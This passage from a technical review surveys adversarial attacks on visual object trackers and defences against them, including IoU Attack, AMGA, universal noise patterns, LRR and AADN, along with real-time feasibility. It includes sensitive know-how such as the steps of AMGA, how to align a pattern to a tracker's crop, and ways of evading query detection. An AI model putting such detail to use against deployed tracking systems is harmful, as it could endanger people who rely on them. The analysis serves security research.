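Jia and colleagues also report slight gains on clean video, and suggest that the defence removes natural disturbances such as camera noise. When Chen and colleagues reran the defence with the official code, it lowered precision from 91.4 to 72.0 per cent on clean video and from 75.9 to 56.1 per cent under IoU Attack. Jia and colleagues chose some parameters by hand for each tracker and attack, which could explain the contradiction. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't choose parameters this way.

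Step 1 also has a weakness that better settings won't remove. Once the tracker has drifted, the defence treats the wrong box as correct and may adjust the frame to make the wrong object easier to track.

### Repainting the frame

LRR restores the search region before the tracker processes it. One network estimates the colour of every pixel from nearby pixels in the current frame and the frames just before it. A second network, given a text label for the target, shifts the points at which the first one samples the image. The image-and-text model CLIP selects this label from a list of categories. Chen and colleagues trained both networks on about 490,000 short sequences with FGSM noise.

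Against IoU Attack, the earlier frames help most. With one input frame, the repainting network alone brings precision to 78.7 per cent, about the same as DISCO, which also works on single images. With five frames, precision reaches 84.0 per cent, and adding the second network raises it to 84.4 without the text label and 85.3 with the label. Part of IoU Attack's noise comes from new random draws on each frame, which may be why comparing neighbouring frames helps to remove it. Against RTAA, going from one frame to five added only one point.

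On UAV123, LRR raised precision under IoU Attack from 70.5 to 78.6 per cent, and clean precision stayed almost the same (79.3 against 79.5). On LaSOT it recovered 6.9 of the 9.2 points lost. However, LRR slows tracking. Chen and colleagues report about 25 frames a second for LRR alone, and the tracker needs another 16 milliseconds per frame. Run one after the other, the two would run at about 18 frames a second.

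*Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster alternative, a network called AADN that processes each search region in a single pass. During training, AADN learns to remove noise designed to distort both the tracker's scores and its box corrections, while the tracker itself stays fixed. AADN adds 4.9 milliseconds per frame, which slows SiamRPN++ from 107 to 70 frames a second.

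AADN recovered 61 per cent of the tracking success that SiamRPN++ lost to IoU Attack on OTB100, but the tracker's score on clean video fell by 7.9 per cent. AADN works less well on trackers it wasn't trained with. On SiamRPN, SiamMask and Ocean, tracking success under attack rose by only 3 to 6 per cent, compared with 24 per cent on SiamRPN++.

None of these experiments tests a defence for a transformer tracker against IoU Attack. Chen and colleagues tested LRR on one such tracker, ToMP-50, but only against RTAA.

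### Resizing, compression and blurring

Much simpler defences can match some of the elaborate ones. Shrinking each image to 90 per cent of its size and enlarging it again raised precision under IoU Attack by 4.4 points, more than DiffPure achieved even with 50 steps, which took 3.4 seconds per frame. With further shrinking, precision under attack fell back to 76.1 per cent at half size and to 63.3 per cent at a tenth, well below the undefended score.

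These methods remove fine detail, so they should do little against low-frequency noise. Resizing removes a wave only if the smaller image has fewer than two pixels per repeat. To remove a wave that repeats every 17 pixels, the defender would have to shrink the image to less than an eighth of its size. At a tenth, the precision of SiamRPN++ on clean video falls to 69.9 per cent. JPEG compression also discards high frequencies first. If low frequencies contribute most to tracking, as Zhou and colleagues found, a filter strong enough to remove the noise would also remove much of the information the tracker uses.

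### When the attacker queries through the defence

Defences that hide the gradient, as image compression does, make white-box attacks harder. An attacker who relies on the tracker's predicted boxes does not use the gradient, so hiding it does not hinder the attack. Boundary Attack beat defensive distillation on classifiers for this reason.

If a defence is part of the running system, every box the attacker reads already reflects its effect, so a search like IoU Attack adapts to the defence even if the attacker doesn't know it exists. The LRR experiments appear to use an easier test, computing the noise on the unprotected tracker and then applying the defence to the finished frame. This tests the defence against an attacker who has an unprotected copy of the tracker, but not against one who queries the protected system.

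Wu and colleagues tested both situations. The table shows their results for SiamRPN++ with AADN on the search region. It gives success scores for OTB100 and LaSOT, and EAO for VOT2018.

| | OTB100 | VOT2018 | LaSOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean video, no defence | 0.695 | 0.352 | 0.496 |
| Clean video, AADN | 0.640 | 0.245 | 0.432 |
| IoU Attack, no defence | 0.499 | 0.129 | 0.334 |
| IoU Attack on the unprotected tracker, then AADN | 0.618 | 0.265 | 0.386 |
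| IoU Attack on the tracker with AADN | 0.627 | 0.334 | 0.432 |

The last row is surprising because IoU Attack did less damage on all three benchmarks when it could adjust to the defence. On LaSOT, the protected tracker scores 0.432 with or without the attack. An attack that can adjust should do more damage, as the Cooling-Shrinking Attack did when it cut success on OTB100 to 0.461 after retraining, compared with 0.561 before.

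Wu and colleagues describe IoU Attack as searching only on frames whose IoU is below a threshold and reusing earlier noise on the rest. The original attack instead searches until the score falls below the threshold. If their version followed their description, it would not have searched on the frames that the defence had protected. AADN may be hard to attack, but this experiment can't establish that. A stronger test would raise the noise limit and the number of queries until the attack succeeded, and report how much of each was needed.

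Another problem with the VOT2018 column is that the protected tracker scores higher under attack than on clean video. The clean EAO of 0.352 is what Jia and colleagues report for SiamRPN++ with the small AlexNet backbone, while the ResNet-50 version scores 0.415. The clean and attacked rows may therefore come from different versions of the tracker.

### Detecting the queries

A defender can also try to detect the attacker's queries. Decision-based attacks on classifiers submit thousands of slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary users rarely do. Some defences therefore keep a record of recent inputs and flag a user whose inputs are too similar to one another.

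This defence would flag ordinary video if applied unchanged to a tracker, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A fixed camera filming a parked car produces hundreds of images that differ by little more than sensor noise. Raising the similarity threshold wouldn't help much, since the noisy versions in an attack may differ from each other more than real frames do. The following argument about how detection could work has not been tested.

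The order of the frames reveals an attack more clearly than their similarity does. In normal use, the tracker receives each frame of a video once. IoU Attack submits about 21 versions of each frame to SiamRPN++, so one second of video at 30 frames a second takes about 630 queries. It also has to return the tracker to its earlier state before each query. A service could count how often a user resets the tracker or resubmits a frame with the same timestamp. A system that accepts only one version of each frame and never returns to an earlier state would prevent this kind of search without a detector.

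DIMBA should be easier to notice if the attacker submits whole videos. It repeats the same video with a different first frame each time, so the later frames are exact copies that a service could recognise with a simple checksum. The attacker could avoid an exact match by adding faint random noise to every frame, but the service could then compare approximate fingerprints of whole videos. The service would have to allow for honest users who run one video several times to track different objects, but they would need only a handful of runs, while DIMBA's settings allow for thousands.

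An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts or submit them slowly. If the detector compares frames, low-frequency noise might also pass for a change in lighting. Such noise may also evade detectors that inspect single frames, such as the one by Zhou and colleagues, which compares the tracker's performance on different frequency bands. Most attacks leave traces in the middle and high bands, but low-frequency noise may not.

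Query detection can't stop an attacker who never queries the protected system. Someone with a copy of the same tracker can search for noise on that copy, and noise prepared in advance, such as Nakka and Salzmann's single pattern, can be applied without querying the victim.

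## What the attacks need to work outside the laboratory

Researchers ran the box-only attacks on recorded benchmark videos, using trackers they controlled. They could spend as long as they wanted on each frame, return the tracker to an earlier state, and control the pixels exactly. For DIMBA, they also had the whole video in advance. Someone attacking a live system may have none of these advantages.

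### Thirty-three milliseconds per frame

A camera that records 30 frames a second delivers a new one every 33 milliseconds. A live attack has to find its noise and add it before the frame reaches the tracker, so it has less time than that. *Universal Low-Frequency Noise Black-Box Attack on Visual Object Tracking* gives these times per frame, in milliseconds:

| Tracker | IoU Attack | Low-frequency noise, live search | Low-frequency noise, generated in advance |
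|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 150 | 128 | 56 |
| DiMP | 212 | 143 | 51 |
| TrTr | 611 | 156 | 62 |
| GRM | 649 | 134 | 53 |

None of these is fast enough. Noise generated in advance comes closest, at 16 to 20 frames a second. An attacker could use it on every second frame, but the clean frame in between may let the tracker recover. IoU Attack on GRM could alter only about one frame in 20.

IoU Attack was also too slow in other measurements. Nakka and Salzmann ran it on three Siamese trackers and got 4.3 to 5.6 frames a second on OTB100 and 1.6 to 3.5 on VOT2018. They left it out of their tests on UAV123 and LaSOT because it would have taken too long. *Towards Adaptive Meta-Gradient Adversarial Examples for Visual Tracking* reports 1.5 frames a second, but its timings may include more than the attack itself. It lists the Cooling-Shrinking Attack at 2.6 frames a second, or 385 milliseconds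 per frame, whereas Yan and colleagues measured less than 9 milliseconds for that attack's noise generator.

Without an attack, SiamRPN++ with its smaller backbone ran at 94 frames a second in Nakka and Salzmann's tests, so it can run three times in the 33 milliseconds available for each frame. One run has to process the frame the attacker finally sends, and another produces the clean box for comparison. That leaves one query for trying a perturbation, while the original IoU Attack experiments used an average of 21 queries per frame. A faster computer on the attacker's side wouldn't help, because the queries run on the victim's hardware.

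### Tests on small devices

Hou and colleagues also ran their attack on a Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer), a phone and a laptop. A lower success score means the attack did more damage.

| Device | Processor | Queries, live search | Success, live search | Queries, noise generated in advance | Success, noise generated in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4B | Main processor | 35 | 0.423 | 59 | 0.406 |
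| | Graphics chip | 23 | 0.405 | 32 | 0.412 |
| iPhone 14 Pro | Main processor | 66 | 0.288 | 111 | 0.274 |
| | Graphics chip | 62 | 0.306 | 95 | 0.325 |
| Laptop | Main processor | 90 | 0.216 | 166 | 0.221 |
| | Graphics card | 105 | 0.212 | 198 | 0.211 |

The table gives no unit for the queries, but they are probably queries per second, since faster devices have higher figures. If so, the Raspberry Pi made 35 queries per second, each a run of the tracker. That is the speed reported for SiamRPN++ on a Titan Xp, a far more powerful graphics card. The tracker in this test must therefore have been much smaller, or it ran on another machine while the Pi only produced the noise.

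The attack did about as much damage on the laptop's main processor as on its graphics card, and noticeably less on the two smaller devices. Even on the Pi, the score is well below the 0.67 to 0.70 that the four trackers in the main experiments reached on OTB100 without an attack. If the figures are queries per second and the video ran at 30 frames a second, the Pi could try only about one pattern per frame, which would be encouraging for an attacker. But the number of queries can't explain all of the damage, because generating the noise in advance raised the query figure on the Pi's main processor by two thirds and hardly changed the score.

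### Returning the tracker to an earlier state

A frame-by-frame search tries many versions of the same frame, and the results are comparable only if the tracker starts each try in the same state. For a Siamese tracker, this mostly means restoring the position and size of the last box. For DiMP, it also means restoring the earlier classifier weights and stored training images, and LTMU has several learned components to restore. In an experiment, the researcher's program can save a copy of all this before each query.

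A live tracker treats every frame it receives as the next one in the video. If the first noisy version of a frame moves the box by 20 pixels, the tracker searches the second version in a region that is off by 20 pixels. DiMP may have learned from the first version by then. The attacker also can't see where the box would have been without noise, because the tracker processes each moment only once.

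If the video is recorded and the tracker always gives the same output for the same input, the attacker can get around this by restarting the video for every try and replaying it up to the frame in question. For a 500-frame video and 21 tries per frame, the tracker would have to process about 2.6 million frames instead of 10,500. At 94 frames a second, this would take almost eight hours instead of two minutes.

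An attacker on a live system could instead try one pattern per frame and treat neighbouring frames as identical. Twenty-one tries would take 0.7 seconds, during which a target moving 4 pixels per frame covers 84 pixels. The attacker would have to work out how much of each change in the box came from the noise and how much from the target's movement. This approach might work for a parked car filmed by a fixed camera, because the box should hardly move without an attack. IoU Attack and DIMBA were not built for this, and we can't judge from their results how well it would work.

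### Knowing the later frames

DIMBA needs the later frames to test each altered first frame, and its search takes at least half an hour for a 500-frame video. In a live system, the first frame reaches the tracker within a fraction of a second, before the later frames exist.

An attacker could use footage of the same scene from another day in place of the missing frames. But the frame that starts the tracker will differ in lighting and pose, so the noise would have to work on an image the attacker has never seen. The attacker also has to know which object the user will select. DIMBA therefore suits recorded files much better, because someone could alter the first frame before an analyst opens the video.

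Some attacks on object detectors have the same problem. Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025), in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, compute one noise pattern, mostly in the background, that makes a detector miss the objects throughout a clip. Each step averages the detector's gradient over every frame, so the attacker needs the complete recording as well as the model.

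### Altering the pixels and reading the boxes

To add digital noise to the video before it reaches the tracker, an attacker must control the camera, the connection or the stored file. An attacker with that control could also freeze the picture, replay old footage or black out the target. Faint noise is worth the trouble only if a person or another program is monitoring the same video and would detect a cruder change.

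Even an attacker who prepares the noise in advance and never searches has to put it in the right place, and access to the tracker's boxes can help with that. Nakka and Salzmann add their pattern inside the tracker, after it has cropped and rescaled the search region. An outsider would have to add the pattern to the full frame, at the position and scale that will line up with the next crop. For a Siamese tracker, both can be calculated from the last box. With the 80-by-60-pixel target in the earlier example, the search region is about 280 pixels wide and the pattern is 255, so the attacker would enlarge the pattern by about a tenth and centre it on that box.

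The attacker also needs to read the tracker's boxes. Rounding them to whole pixels would hinder the attack only slightly, by hiding the faintest effects and producing some ties early in the search. But many products don't output a box. A drone that follows a person turns the box into motor commands, so an attacker watching from the ground would see only the drone's movements, which are a delayed and smoothed version of the box's.

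An attacker could buy the same model of drone, feed it recorded video on a workbench and read the bounding boxes from its software. This would avoid the time limit, and restarting the drone would be a crude reset. But a frame-by-frame search would find noise for the recorded frames, while the attack has to work on new ones.

An attacker may also not need to rely on the tracker's output boxes alone. *Towards Adaptive Meta-Gradient Adversarial Examples for Visual Tracking* reports experiments on seven trackers, all downloaded from a public code repository. If a product contains one of these trackers, or a close relative, the attacker can compute gradients on the public version. Searching with only the boxes makes most sense when the tracker's internals are secret but the attacker can run it at will.

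### One pattern for every video

Preparing noise on another model avoids the live search. It needs gradients, but not the victim's. Nakka and Salzmann trained their universal pattern on SiamRPN++ with a ResNet-50 backbone and compared it with IoU Attack on three other trackers, using OTB100:

| Tracker | Success, no attack | Success, IoU Attack | Success, universal pattern | Speed under IoU Attack (frames a second) | Speed under universal pattern (frames a second) |
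|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamBAN | 0.692 | 0.513 | 0.198 | 5.6 | 71.7 |
| SiamCAR | 0.696 | 0.595 | 0.292 | 4.3 | 70.2 |
| SiamRPN++, smaller backbone | 0.657 | 0.505 | 0.212 | 4.5 | 90 |

The prepared pattern does far more damage and hardly slows the tracker. However, all three victims are Siamese trackers, like the model that supplied the gradients. DiMP works differently, and the pattern hardly affected it on this benchmark, whereas IoU Attack noticeably degraded its tracking in the original experiments. Querying the victim can therefore still be worthwhile when the attacker has no model similar to it.

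The same researchers also combined prepared noise with live feedback. They made 12 noise patterns, each pushing the tracker's box in a different direction. In every frame, they compared the box's position with the path they wanted it to follow and added the pattern that pushed it toward that path. This takes one ordinary run of the tracker per frame and no resets, so it suits a live system much better than IoU Attack does.

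In the harder of two tests, the box had to stay 80 pixels to one side of the target and 80 pixels above or below it, with a noise limit of 16 grey levels. The box was within 20 pixels of the planned position in 48.7 per cent of frames for SiamRPN++ with the smaller backbone, and in 30.1 to 35.0 per cent for SiamBAN, SiamCAR and Ocean-online. The attacker must know the target's real position to plan such a path and needs gradients to make the patterns.

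### Transfer from image classifiers

AMGA, the attack in *Towards Adaptive Meta-Gradient Adversarial Examples for Visual Tracking*, doesn't need a tracker at all. Its gradients come from eight image classifiers, including ResNet-152 and VGG-19. The attack works like this:

1. Pick several of the classifiers at random and combine their predictions for the frame.
2. Change the frame in small steps that make the combined prediction worse. Momentum from earlier steps keeps the direction steady.
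3. Take a further step using a classifier that was not in the group, so that the noise depends less on the models that produced it.
4. Smooth the noise with a Gaussian filter and add it to the first frame.

On OTB100, AMGA lowered the success score of OSTrack from 0.676 to 0.374 and that of MixFormer from 0.690 to 0.388. Random noise lowered them only to 0.592 and 0.639. Transformer trackers are therefore vulnerable to transferred noise, even from models built for another task. An earlier test by Jia and colleagues had suggested otherwise, since a universal pattern made for classifiers lowered SiamRPN++'s score by only 2.7 points. AMGA lowered it by 21.9 points. AMGA computes new noise for each video and uses many models, and either could explain its larger effect.

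GOT-10k allows a rough comparison with IoU Attack, which Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues ran on three of the same trackers. The table gives the share of average overlap that each tracker lost.

| Tracker | Random noise, AMGA experiments | AMGA | IoU Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransT | 13.8% | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| MixFormer | 5.3% | 23.9% | 10.2% |
| DiMP | 15.5% | 30.0% | 8.8% |

AMGA does much more damage to MixFormer and DiMP, while IoU Attack does more to TransT. But the random-noise column makes AMGA's lead less impressive, because random noise alone accounts for about half of DiMP's loss and nearly three quarters of TransT's. Random noise also did more damage to DiMP in these experiments than IoU Attack did in the other study, so the two studies probably used different noise levels.

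AMGA's effect depends on the amount of noise. With the standard smoothing, the reported signal-to-noise ratio corresponds to a typical change of 6 to 7 grey levels per colour value. With a narrower filter, the change was about 12 grey levels, and the drop in SiamRPN++'s success score grew from 21.9 to 25.9 points.

AMGA's listed speed is 1.1 frames a second, slower even than IoU Attack in the same table. If it only has to prepare the first frame, the delay of about 0.9 seconds occurs once. That would be too long for a tracker that starts on a live frame, but not for a system that freezes the picture while the user draws the box.

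### When the tracker follows many objects

A multi-object tracker outputs a set of boxes in each frame, each with an identity number that should stay with the same object. An attacker can make the tracker miss objects, report ones that aren't there or swap identities between objects. The usual overall score, HOTA, combines how well the tracker detects objects with how well it keeps their identities.

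Many of these systems track by detection. A detector finds the objects in every frame, and a Kalman filter uses each known object's previous position and speed to predict where it should be. A matching algorithm then links the new detections to the predictions. Since the filter models movement as smooth, it might absorb some of the errors an attack causes.

*Adversarial Tracking* tested an attack on four trackers that link detections across frames (SORT, Deep SORT, Strong SORT and OC-SORT), using simulated driving videos. The attack used the detector's gradients to raise its confidence everywhere and shrink its boxes, which filled the picture with small false detections. It took only one gradient step per frame and carried the noise forward to the next, so it did little harm in the first few frames and more later.

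With the detector YOLOv3, the HOTA score fell from 53–56 per cent to 15–17 per cent. With YOLOv4, it fell to 25–27 per cent. Another score, MOTA, is 100 per cent minus the number of errors as a percentage of the number of true objects. Its worst value was −773 per cent, or nearly nine errors for every true object.

The Kalman filter didn't prevent the damage. It may have reduced it, but all four trackers use such a filter, so there is no unfiltered result for comparison. A filter is also poorly suited to this attack because it can correct the path of an object the system already follows, but it doesn't establish whether a new detection is real. Checking the type of object helped more against a universal version of the noise, since most of the false detections were birds for YOLOv3 and chairs for YOLOv4. A driving system that tracks only vehicles would discard many of them.

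Newer multi-object trackers represent each object by a learned vector, which they pass from frame to frame instead of using a separate filter. Researchers call these vectors "track queries", but they are unrelated to an attacker's queries. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* describes two ways to attack this design. One fills the tracker's limited object slots with false objects, and the other corrupts the vectors so that the tracker no longer recognises objects it was following.

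A single bad frame can do lasting damage here, much as a bad first frame can for a Siamese tracker. In one example, the attack altered frame 10 and the tracker MeMOTR lost every object. It began to pick up new ones only at frame 25, although the frames in between were clean. On crowded scenes with about 150 people per frame, corrupting the vectors lowered MeMOTR's HOTA from 69.6 to 37.7. Each attacked frame took about three seconds to prepare on an RTX 3090 graphics card, roughly 90 times the limit for live video.

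The attack needs gradients from the whole tracker, and its noise transferred unevenly to other trackers. Noise computed on MOTRv2 over three frames lowered the HOTA of CO-MOT, a tracker with a similar detector, from 58.2 to 44.8. The same noise lowered MeMOTR's HOTA only from 67.4 to 60.1, while noise computed on MeMOTR lowered it to 29.1. MOTR lost as much from noise computed on MOTRv2 or CO-MOT as from noise computed on MOTR itself. MOTR may be fragile to almost any noise of that strength, which a test with random noise could check.

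Neither of these papers tests an attack that uses only the tracker's outputs. In principle, an attacker could get plenty of feedback from the outputs by counting the boxes, watching for identity changes and measuring how far each box has moved from its clean position. But IoU Attack wouldn't apply directly, because the attacker would first have to match the boxes in one run to those in another. Resetting would also be harder, since the tracker stores a separate history for every object. An attacker targeting only one object could ignore the rest, which would make the problem more like single-object tracking.

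### Changing the scene or the camera

Physical attacks don't require breaking into the video stream. Earlier work used posters and textures, and Nakka and Salzmann point out that a poster works in real time because the attacker prepares it in advance. The physical attacks described in their paper and in Guo and colleagues' rely on gradients or target a simple early tracker, so we can learn little from them about what an attacker could do with only the tracker's output boxes.

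*Out of Sight, Out of Track* simulates camera interference that causes motion blur and coloured stripes, within limits taken from earlier measurements on real cameras. The version that corrupts the tracker's memory lowered HOTA by 5 to 19 points, depending on the tracker and dataset. The researchers chose the blur and stripes using gradients and did not test the complete attack on real hardware.

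A search that uses only boxes would be very awkward to carry out physically. For each query, the attacker would have to change the poster or the interference and film again, while the target and the light also changed. The attacker could run the search in a simulation first, but the result might not transfer to the real camera and tracker.
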